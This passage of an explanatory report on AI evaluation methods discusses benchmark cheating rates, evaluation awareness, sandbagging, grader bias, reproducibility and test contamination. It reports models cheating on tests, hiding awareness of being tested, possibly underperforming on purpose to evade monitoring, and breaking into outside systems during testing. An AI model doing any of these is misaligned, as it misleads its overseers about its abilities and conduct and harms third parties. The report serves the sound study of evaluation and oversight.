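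Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic got a different result in an experiment that CAISI cites. They made benchmark tasks impossible, so that any success had to come from cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. The two results may differ because a capable model can solve many of the institute's tasks without cheating, but none of the impossible ones.

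### When 60 successes become 48

Suppose that Model A and Model B each attempt a hacking test 100 times, and Model A succeeds in 60 runs and Model B in 45. Model A leads by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 29, so the evaluator reports that Model A is better at hacking. Reviewers then read the full transcript of each run and find that Model A looked up the answer in 12 of its successes and Model B in one.

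If the evaluator counts those runs as failures, the scores become 48 and 44. The lead shrinks to 4 points, with an interval from about −10 to 18, so the test no longer shows which model is better. If the alarm threshold is 50%, Model A also drops from above it to below it.

The evaluator could instead discard the 12 runs, which leaves Model A with 48 successes in 88 runs, or 55%, and puts it back above the threshold. But if the model took shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, the remaining runs are easier on average than the original set. Counting the 12 runs as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. The evaluator can find out by closing the loophole and running those tasks again.

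METR (2026) faced the same choice in June when estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
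| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR accepted none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

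A model's tendency to cheat also matters in itself, because an agent that fakes a result in a test may do the same in real work. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for models across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

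TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants rates very close to 0% because agents have opportunities to take shortcuts many times a day. If an agent had 200 opportunities a day and behaved as it did in the scenarios, it would take between one and two shortcuts a day at a rate of 0.8% and about 126 at 62.8%.

The gap between the best and worst models is too wide to dismiss as a scoring detail. An evaluator should be much more suspicious of an unreviewed capability score from Gemini 3.8 Flash than of one from GPT-6.2 Astra. It is harder to say how often GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in ordinary work, because OpenAI also found that it shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

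### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The easiest method is to count how often a model mentions a test in its answers or written reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this Anthropic model, released in 2025, did so about 13% of the time, far more than earlier Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a related measure, "verbalized metagaming", which covers reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded.

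Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic found patterns in Sonnet 4.5 that represented ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", and these grew stronger during training. When Anthropic suppressed them, the model mentioned tests much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even then it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its better results. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test simply made the model's ethical principles more prominent, but couldn't rule out that awareness was partly responsible for the low rates of deception it measured.

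The number of remarks a model makes about being tested can change for reasons other than its awareness of tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more refusals and a new way of phrasing refusals. Internal measures can also be unreliable, since a pattern that responds to suspicious content may respond to a real scam as well as to a test.

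In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, this makes behavioural tests weaker evidence of good conduct and leaves the company less confident that its models could not exploit gaps in its monitoring. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report.

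OpenAI reported in its November 2026 system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points out that the older model was already highly aware of tests, even when it did not mention them. He expects later versions to always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes its approach.

### Why silence proves nothing

The share of runs in which a model mentions being tested equals the share in which it notices the test, multiplied by the fraction of those in which it says so. A model that mentions the test in 2% of runs might notice it in 4% and say so in half of those, or notice it in 80% and say so in one in 40 of those. Evaluators don't know how often a model that notices a test says so, so they can't work out from the 2% how often it notices.

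A fall in how often a model mentions tests is just as hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests far less often than GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been worse at spotting tests, or it may have spotted them without saying so in its reasoning. Research on cheating by the UK's AISI supports the second possibility but doesn't establish it. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about a forbidden action in their reasoning before taking it. When researchers asked them afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

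For one audit, researchers at Anthropic chose the main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention a test. They said this precaution was far from enough.

### Deliberate underperformance

According to Kumari, Anthropic's August report considers several reasons a model might sandbag. A person could instruct it to, or it could do so on its own to avoid the task, improve its chances of release, or reduce the monitoring it faces. A low score on a biology test would look the same in each case.

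The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra show how hard it is to tell whether a score can be trusted. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, it scored slightly lower on OpenAI's high-level biology tests and slightly higher on the hardest tests. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model sensed it was being tested and was less inclined to do well.

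He may be right, but a model that underperformed on every biology test would not have improved so much on Sequitur's. The evaluators also used different tasks, and a new model can be worse at some things. Separating these explanations would require trying harder to elicit the missing skill and seeing whether the score recovered. A recovery can expose sandbagging, but the lack of one doesn't rule it out. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging in GPT-6 Astra.

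### Remedies and their limits

Transcript review is the main defence against shortcuts. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reviewed every run in three groups of tasks and found that checking only unusually high scores misses failed attempts to cheat. AI reviewers can cover more runs, but they produce many false alarms. If a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 runs, a reviewer that catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs will flag 90 real cases and 495 false ones. About 85% of its warnings will be wrong, and it will miss ten cases.

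CAISI therefore has people check what its AI reviewers find. It started with reviewers that flagged too much, gave them the intended solutions and examples of what to ignore, and combined the results from several models. The UK institute also has people read transcripts for every capability result it publishes, and to its knowledge, cheating has not inflated those results. It warns that this may get harder as models improve.

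Evaluators can also close loopholes, but each restriction may remove something an attacker would have. CAISI now runs coding tests offline. In cyber tests, it allows software installation and access to a list of approved websites, because consulting manuals and reference tables is a normal part of hacking. It also rewrote its CVE-Bench prompt, which had barred models from using anything beyond the materials provided. Models may now download the target's source code but may not look up an attack on it. Evaluators who enforce such a rule should count a violation as a failure, or models that ignore the rules will outscore those that follow them.

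Graders also need checking. NAAIMES advises evaluators of agents to compare an automated grader with human judgements. The sample they use should include runs that passed by an unexpected route, because agreement could be excellent on mostly ordinary answers without revealing the grader's worst fault. Human judges can make the same mistake if they see only the final answer and not how the agent reached it.

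To make tests harder to recognise, Anthropic builds scenarios from real internal transcripts and gives them realistic infrastructure. This should help, but the company acknowledges that its measures of whether a model is aware of being tested are imperfect, so it can't be sure how much. These scenarios also provide little evidence about rare situations that no transcript contains.

Anthropic therefore also relies on arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models after release. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had already argued that its model had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, had limited skill at long software tasks, and could not undermine the tests of its alignment. The supporting work included "model organism" exercises, in which researchers train a model to misbehave and see whether their methods catch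 it.

The benefit of combining evidence depends on how independent the pieces are. If three checks each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If all three fail whenever the model recognises that someone is watching, they could all miss it close to 30% of the time.

### Can behavioural tests still support a claim of safety?

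OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", a claim based partly on how the model behaved in tests. Apollo Research, which had also tested the model, concluded in a passage quoted by Transformer that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised the tests.

Invented numbers can illustrate Apollo's reasoning. Before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would misbehave in real use. A safe model would pass the test 99% of the time, and an unsafe one that can't recognise tests would pass 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 2.5%. If an unsafe model instead recognised the test 90% of the time and behaved well whenever it did, it would pass 91% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance that the model is unsafe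 only from 20% to about 19%.

Defenders of behavioural tests can question whether an unsafe model would behave well whenever it recognised a test. Models that showed plenty of awareness have still cheated in front of evaluators. METR took GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. The alternatives also have problems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* recommends that regulators prefer behavioural tests of deception to questions about a model's self-knowledge, because memorised text can produce the answers. It adds that responsible researchers may never be able to make tests for the most dangerous properties fully realistic.

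Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also isolates such models more strictly, monitors everything they do, and requires them to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with the company overall, but thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed.

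There is more reason to discount a clean result than to ignore the tests. A failure still gives developers something to investigate, but a pass means little until they know how often the test would miss a badly behaved model. Researchers can estimate that rate by running the test on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a fault, although such faults may be easier to find than ones that arise in training.

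Failures may also become harder to see. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less in tests, because training might have taught them to avoid detection. It doesn't think an ordinary pre-release test can establish whether this has happened, since outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

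## Can another team get the same result?

An outside team could check the hospital cyber test, in which the model solved 12 of 40 tasks, in three ways. It could rerun the developer's code on the same tasks, write new code from the developer's published description, or plant 40 flaws of its own and see whether the model again solves about 30%.

If a rerun gives a different score, something in the process varies by chance or has changed since the original run. If a rerun matches but newly written code does not, the description probably left out something important. If both match but the model solves 60% of the new tasks, the developer measured its own 40 tasks accurately but drew too broad a conclusion from them. The EU Code's definition of reproducibility mainly describes a rerun, but a regulator worried about hospitals also needs to know how the model performs on new tasks.

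### Why a rerun can give a different score

| Source of variation | What can differ | What a second team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model picks each token partly at random | The settings, and results from several runs |
| Serving set-up | The host's chips, numerical precision and limits on text length | The host's name and the dates of the runs |
| Prompt wording | Instructions, worked examples and answer format | The exact text |
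| Agent software | Tools, retries, token limits and handling of errors | The code and its version number |
| Grader | The rule, person or model that marks the answers | The marking instructions, and the version of any grading model |
| Model version | The provider updates or withdraws the model | The exact version, and saved logs in case it disappears |

Evaluators often try to remove the randomness by setting a model's temperature to zero. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

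The same model often doesn't give the same output for the same prompt, because of rounding. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds after each step, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 as 101. Companies that host models process many customers' requests together, and the order of the additions can change with how busy the servers are. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different. If rounding changed the model's pick at one token in 10,000, an agent that writes 50,000 tokens would have less than a 1% chance of finishing a run without such a change.

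Testing at a temperature of zero can also hide a danger. If a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time at its normal temperature, it will probably refuse almost every time at zero, so the tester would miss harmful answers that some users would get.

Current models' results still vary between runs. *EarthRecord* (November 2026) tested how well AI agents analyse satellite images by asking each model the same 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, never right on 20, and right on some runs but not others on 13. GPT-6 Luna was inconsistent in this way on 100 questions. It averaged about 40% on a single run but answered only 19% of the questions correctly all three times.

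### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample from a larger class, the 95% interval for its success rate on that class is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. That gives 6.4 percentage points either way, or about 64% to 76%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, because n is under a square root.

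If a second model scores about the same on a different 200 questions, the margin for the difference between the two scores is about 9 points (6.4 × √2), so a developer couldn't conclude from a five-point lead that its new model was better. The comparison is more precise if both models answer the same questions, because a hard set lowers both scores and much of that effect cancels out in the difference. If the correlation between the two models' results is r, the margin is 6.4 × √(2(1 − r)), or 6.4 points when r is 0.5. At that correlation, using the same questions narrows the margin as much as doubling the number of questions would, at no extra cost.

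Related questions widen the margin of error. Suppose the 200 questions come in groups of five, each about the same laboratory procedure, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. A model that misunderstands the procedure will tend to get several of the five wrong. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, so the margin grows by a factor of √2.2, or about 1.5, to 9.4 points. The 200 questions are then about as informative as 91 unrelated ones.

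Reassuring results need the same care. If a model fails all 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. But if the evaluator made ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model either can or can't do a given task, the 100 attempts provide only ten independent pieces of evidence. The model might then be able to do up to 26% of similar tasks.

These margins cover chance in the choice of questions and in the model's answers, but they leave out most of the other causes in the table. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) warns that they omit variation from prompt wording and the choice of grading model. A second team that rewords the prompt may therefore get a score outside the interval more often than one time in 20. Even so, reporting a plain interval would improve on most benchmark papers,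 which compare models without any measure of uncertainty.

### The benchmark itself or the tasks it represents

A score can describe how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions, or how well it would do on all questions of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and argues that evaluators should state which one they are estimating because the margins of error are different.

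For the model that scored 70% on 200 questions, the variance of a single answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If 0.15 of that comes from some questions being much harder for the model than others, and 0.06 comes from inconsistent answers to the same question, the margins of error, in percentage points, are as follows.

| | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Generalized accuracy | 6.4 | 5.6 |

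Repeating the run averages out the model's inconsistency, so the evaluator can measure benchmark accuracy very precisely. Repetition hardly improves the estimate of generalized accuracy, because the evaluator still has only 200 questions. A developer that runs 40 hacking tasks 50 times each will get almost the same average score if it repeats the whole evaluation, but it will still have tested the model on only 40 tasks.

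The usual formula for one run gives 6.4 points in either case, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the paper, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, the model that is better on this test may not be better on another.

Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical technique that other sciences have used for a long time. In a simple version,

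log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly. Each model has its own ability. The difficulties vary at random around an average, as if someone had drawn the questions from a large pool. If a model's ability is 1, it has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The evaluator estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so every model's answers help to show how hard each question is.

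They tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from simple averages but had narrower intervals.

The method can also show whether the failures behind a score are likely to recur on the same questions. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and the other with judgements about logical arguments. On the table problems, their results were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more from one question to another. A rerun would therefore tend to repeat the same failures on the table problems and produce more new ones on the logical arguments.

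On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty labels assigned by question writers only weakly matched how hard the questions were for models. This is a problem for developers who rule out a danger because a model failed an easier stand-in task, since people usually decide which task is easier. A model that fails a task that seems simple to a biologist may still succeed at one that seems hard.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, including that the benchmark's questions resemble a random draw from the wider class. Few benchmark designers choose questions that way. The wider class also contains only questions like those in the benchmark, so even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy on small programs with planted flaws would not be an estimate of accuracy on hospital software.

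### Joint tests by several governments

In late 2024 the US, UK and Singapore institutes tried to get the same results from the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download its weights, so no provider could change or withdraw it during the test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed NAAIMES, reported these scores on GSM8K, the school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

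| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic instructions and four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, with reasoning before the answer |

On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, but their scores still differed by 6.5 points. By sharing their code and logs and reading the transcripts together, the teams traced the differences to token limits and to the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text. After the correction, the Singapore and US scores were 0.2 points apart.

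A short description of the method was not enough to reproduce a score on one of the simplest and best-known benchmarks. An agent test involves far more choices, so teams that work only from a description should expect larger gaps between their scores. On SQuAD2.0, by contrast, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt affected scores. The US team, which spent the most time on its prompt, scored highest.

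The network's second exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), looked at whether results change with the language of the test. The third tested agents and had two parts, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

In the cyber part, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 hacking tasks. They agreed on a common set-up, with ten attempts at each task, and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. But the tools overlapped, and both programming languages stayed installed on the machine, so an agent that lost one tool could often do the same work with another.

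Much of the variation came from the models themselves. One model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and the other model did so on 39. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. This is roughly what we would expect from Keller's distinction, since more attempts can't make up for a limited number of tasks.

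The other part covered fraud and leaks of private data in nine languages. Two models acted as agents, and people and two AI graders judged whether each had behaved safely. Singapore ran all the main tests, so the exercise couldn't show whether another country would have got the same scores. Each figure came from a single run of 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. Korea separately varied one model's temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect on how often it behaved safely.

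The exercise was more informative about graders. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the human verdict on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the human annotators. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators counted it as a failure, but an AI grader might pass it because the agent hadn't finished. For Mandarin Chinese, both AI graders were stricter than the annotators, so an evaluator can't correct the AI grades by lowering every score by the same amount.

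A biased grader can make a wrong result look reliable. Suppose an agent behaves safely in 46% of runs, and a grader wrongly passes 20% of the unsafe runs and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. The reported safety rate will be close to 54.5% (0.46 × 0.95 + 0.54 × 0.20), and extra runs will only narrow the confidence interval around that wrong figure. This is why *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calls statistical tests on an AI grader's raw scores especially dangerous.

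The paper offers tests that correct for a grader's bias by combining human and AI marks. In the example, people would mark a random sample to find the two error rates, which the team could then use to recover the true figure as (0.545 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 0.46. The correction widens the interval because the error rates are also estimates. It also assumes the human marks are correct, although Seah and colleagues found that annotators sometimes disagreed about the same run.

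### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats variation between runs as worth measuring. It borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering, where good average performance is not enough, and divides reliability into four parts: consistency across identical runs, robustness to small changes, predictability of failures, and severity of the harm failures cause.

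They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 research tasks that involve browsing and handling files. The other was the airline section of τ-bench. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent tried every task five times, at zero temperature where the provider allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

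The paper scores an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and averages the scores over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task gets 1. With four successes in five runs it gets 0.36, and with three it gets 0.04. Five runs is a small sample, so an agent whose success depended on a coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0. Because the formula was public, four readers were able to find a mistake in the calculation given in an earlier version of the paper.

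Consistency was low in all the models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in different orders. They handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased an instruction, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA.

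Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task. In *EarthRecord*, by contrast, weaker models were usually less consistent. The two studies used different tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues tested older models with only one agent design per benchmark, so it isn't clear which pattern is more general.

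*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, reports a similar gap on very easy questions. Its 544 prompts are grouped into families of four closely related questions. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

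Much of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will give four independent right answers in a row only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The questions are also unusually likely to produce errors, because the designers kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general. But the five best models solved at least one question in every family, which suggests they usually had the skill but didn't use it consistently. About 73% of the wrong answers across all the models involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

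A model that only sometimes succeeds at a harmful task is still dangerous if attackers can keep trying, and a safeguard has to work every time to stop them. If a safeguard blocks 97% of harmful requests and its failures are independent, someone who sends 50 has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of getting at least one through. A risk evaluation that reports only the average hides both problems, even if another team can reproduce that average exactly.

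### What a report must contain

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. The standard covers question sets, though they expect it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber tests.

| Subject | What the report should state |
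|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The capability and risk scenario; which results would rule the capability in or out; a sample question and response |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions; how the team wrote and checked the marking criteria; who or what graded the answers, and how graders compared |
| Elicitation | The exact model version; which safeguards were active; the prompts, tools and other methods |
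| Model's performance | The average or highest score; its uncertainty; the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Comparison | Who the human participants were and how they took the test, or why there were none and what the score is compared with |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have disproved it; expected performance of future models; time allowed for review before release; notable disagreements |

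The entries on elicitation and grading would have helped in the GSM8K case, but only if the institutes had reported details as specific as token limits. McCaslin and colleagues give another example of a missing detail. To make a published multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols harder and more realistic, OpenAI made its questions open-ended for its o3 model. That may well have improved the test, but outsiders can't follow such a change without good documentation, and scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

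The last row goes beyond reproducibility. Mowshowitz asked what result would have changed Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5.2, and under STREAM, all developers are expected to state what result would have changed theirs.

STREAM rates only how an evaluation is reported, so a badly designed evaluation could get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a very detailed report may not allow outsiders to repeat every result, because developers often test private versions of models. If details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

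Logs can fill part of the remaining gap. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* defines log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs during a test. The inputs include the task, instructions and tools. The execution is the loop in which the model acts and reads the results. The outputs include the agent's final answer, and a published score reflects only the outputs.

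In the joint cyber exercise, both models failed most Cybench tasks. According to the logs, one used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs, while the other usually stopped long before the limit. Doubling the limit hardly raised the first model's success rate, though an evaluator who saw only the logs might conclude that it just needed more tokens.

The teams also used the logs to work out how the models would have done with fewer tokens. They counted a run as a success under a smaller limit only if the model had solved the task within that many tokens. This gave them results for a range of limits without rerunning the models, and showed that both models stopped improving before one million tokens. The UK institute's tests of longer attacks found gains up to 100 million tokens, so the levelling off probably depends on the models and tasks. The same technique would work for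 a model that no one can rerun because its provider has withdrawn it.

NAAIMES refers evaluators to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint guide by UK AISI and CAISI, and recommends labelling every log with its purpose, settings and relation to other runs. Without such labels, an outsider who received 3,000 logs from the hospital team couldn't tell the final runs from those made while the team was still repairing the sandbox. NAAIMES also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down their methods and draft the report before testing.

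### Identical procedures or tuned ones

Scores can depend heavily on whether evaluators give every model the same prompt or tune the prompt to each model. On SQuAD2.0, the same model scored five to nine points higher with the US team's more carefully written prompt than with the others, as much as many developers gain from a new release.

Testing two models with identical settings can still favor one of them. In the joint cyber exercise, higher temperatures lowered one model's success rate but not the other's, so the gap between them depended on which shared temperature the evaluators chose. The settings also weren't quite identical, because only one model had additional limits on unlikely tokens. Agent software raises the same problem. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement treats the model and its agent software together as the thing being tested, because software that suits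 one model may limit another's performance.

Tuning makes models harder to compare, but it doesn't have to make a result harder to reproduce. Once the hospital team publishes its final prompt, tools and settings, anyone with access to the model can rerun the evaluation. Others can't easily repeat the search that led to that prompt. A second team that starts afresh may find a better prompt, which would show that the developer was wrong to claim it had found the model's limit, even if its reported score was correct.

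Evaluators can standardise the search for a prompt instead of the prompt itself. They might allow each model two days of work, 20 prompt variants and the same set of tuning tasks, and record everything they discard. Two teams that follow this procedure will probably end up with different prompts. If the model solves about 30% of the final tasks with either team's prompt, the result doesn't depend much on who did the tuning. If it solves 30% with one and 55% with the other, the choice of team matters more than the statistical margin of error, and a developer with an alarm threshold of 40% should act on the higher score.

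If there is money for only one result, a decision about danger should use the tuned one. But adding a run with a plain, published prompt costs little more and gives outsiders a score they can check in an afternoon. If they can't reproduce even that score, they have good reason to ask for the logs before relying on the tuned one.

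## Can tests be shared without spoiling them or causing harm?

An outside team could check the hospital cyber test most easily if the developer published its 40 tasks, code and logs. But later models might then train on the tasks and pass by memorizing the solutions, and criminals might copy methods from the logs. A capable agent can also damage other people's computers during the test, even if the developer publishes nothing.

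Supporters of openness point out that without it, outsiders have to take a company's word. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting this but objects that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. This objection is slightly too strong, because one victim, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion itself. But according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face didn't know whose model was responsible until OpenAI came forward.

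*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) contrasts these disclosures with OpenAI's new mathematical results, which came with proofs that others could check. Taylor wants safety benchmarks to be public too. Openness also lets researchers find mistakes by reading the tasks, as they did with the wrong answer keys in τ-bench.

The best argument for keeping a test secret is that publication is irreversible, whereas a developer can still publish a secret test later. Publishing dangerous content is irreversible too. The planted flaws in the hospital test are harmless because nobody uses the programs that contain them. But if an agent finds an unknown flaw in real hospital software, its log contains a working attack. In biology, even a question can be hazardous if it reveals which step usually fails and how to fix it.

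### How contamination distorts a score

Test material can enter training data by accident, for example when a developer collects web text that includes a forum post discussing a benchmark's answers. Manheim notes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that material from evaluations of earlier models can get in too. Even without a leak, developers often train on similar questions to do better on a known test.

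Suppose a model can solve 50% of a benchmark's 200 questions without having seen the answers, but 60 of the questions have leaked with their answers. If the model remembers all 60 answers and solves half of the other 140 questions, it scores (60 + 70) ÷ 200 = 65%. Those 15 extra points could raise a false alarm if the benchmark tests for a dangerous capability. If it tests whether the model refuses harmful requests, a leak can give false reassurance, because the model may have learned to refuse the published requests and still comply with new ones.

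### Detecting a leak

A developer can search its training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This search misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually can't run it because they lack the data. They can give the model the first half of a question and check whether it produces the second half word for word. A model that does so was almost certainly trained on the question, but one that doesn't may still have memorized the answer.

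*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) proposes a statistical check for whether a model was trained on a benchmark file. The evaluator compares the probability the model assigns to the questions in their published order with the probabilities it assigns to, say, 99 random shuffles. Because the published order is arbitrary, it has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable if the model wasn't trained on the file. The check requires access to the model's probabilities, and it fails if the developer shuffled the questions before training.

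Evaluators can also write new questions of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the two sets. If the model gets 65% on 200 public questions and 50% on 200 new ones, the gap is 15 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. The new questions might be harder, so the evaluator can also run an older model that finished training before either set existed. If the older model does equally well on both sets, difficulty probably doesn't explain the newer model's gap.

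### Marker strings, private items and fresh items

A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random code that designers put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search for the code and delete those files before training. If a model can recite the code, it was probably trained on a document that contained it. This defence works only if developers run the search and people who copy the questions also copy the code. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks, has such a code, but OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that parts of BIG-bench had still got into GPT-4's training data.

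In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposes publishing the questions but disguising the answers with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns text into a code that nobody can practically reverse. An evaluator hashes the model's answer and checks whether the result matches the published code. This suits sensitive subjects because readers don't see the solutions. It works badly for multiple-choice questions, since anyone can hash every option and see which one matches. It also rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

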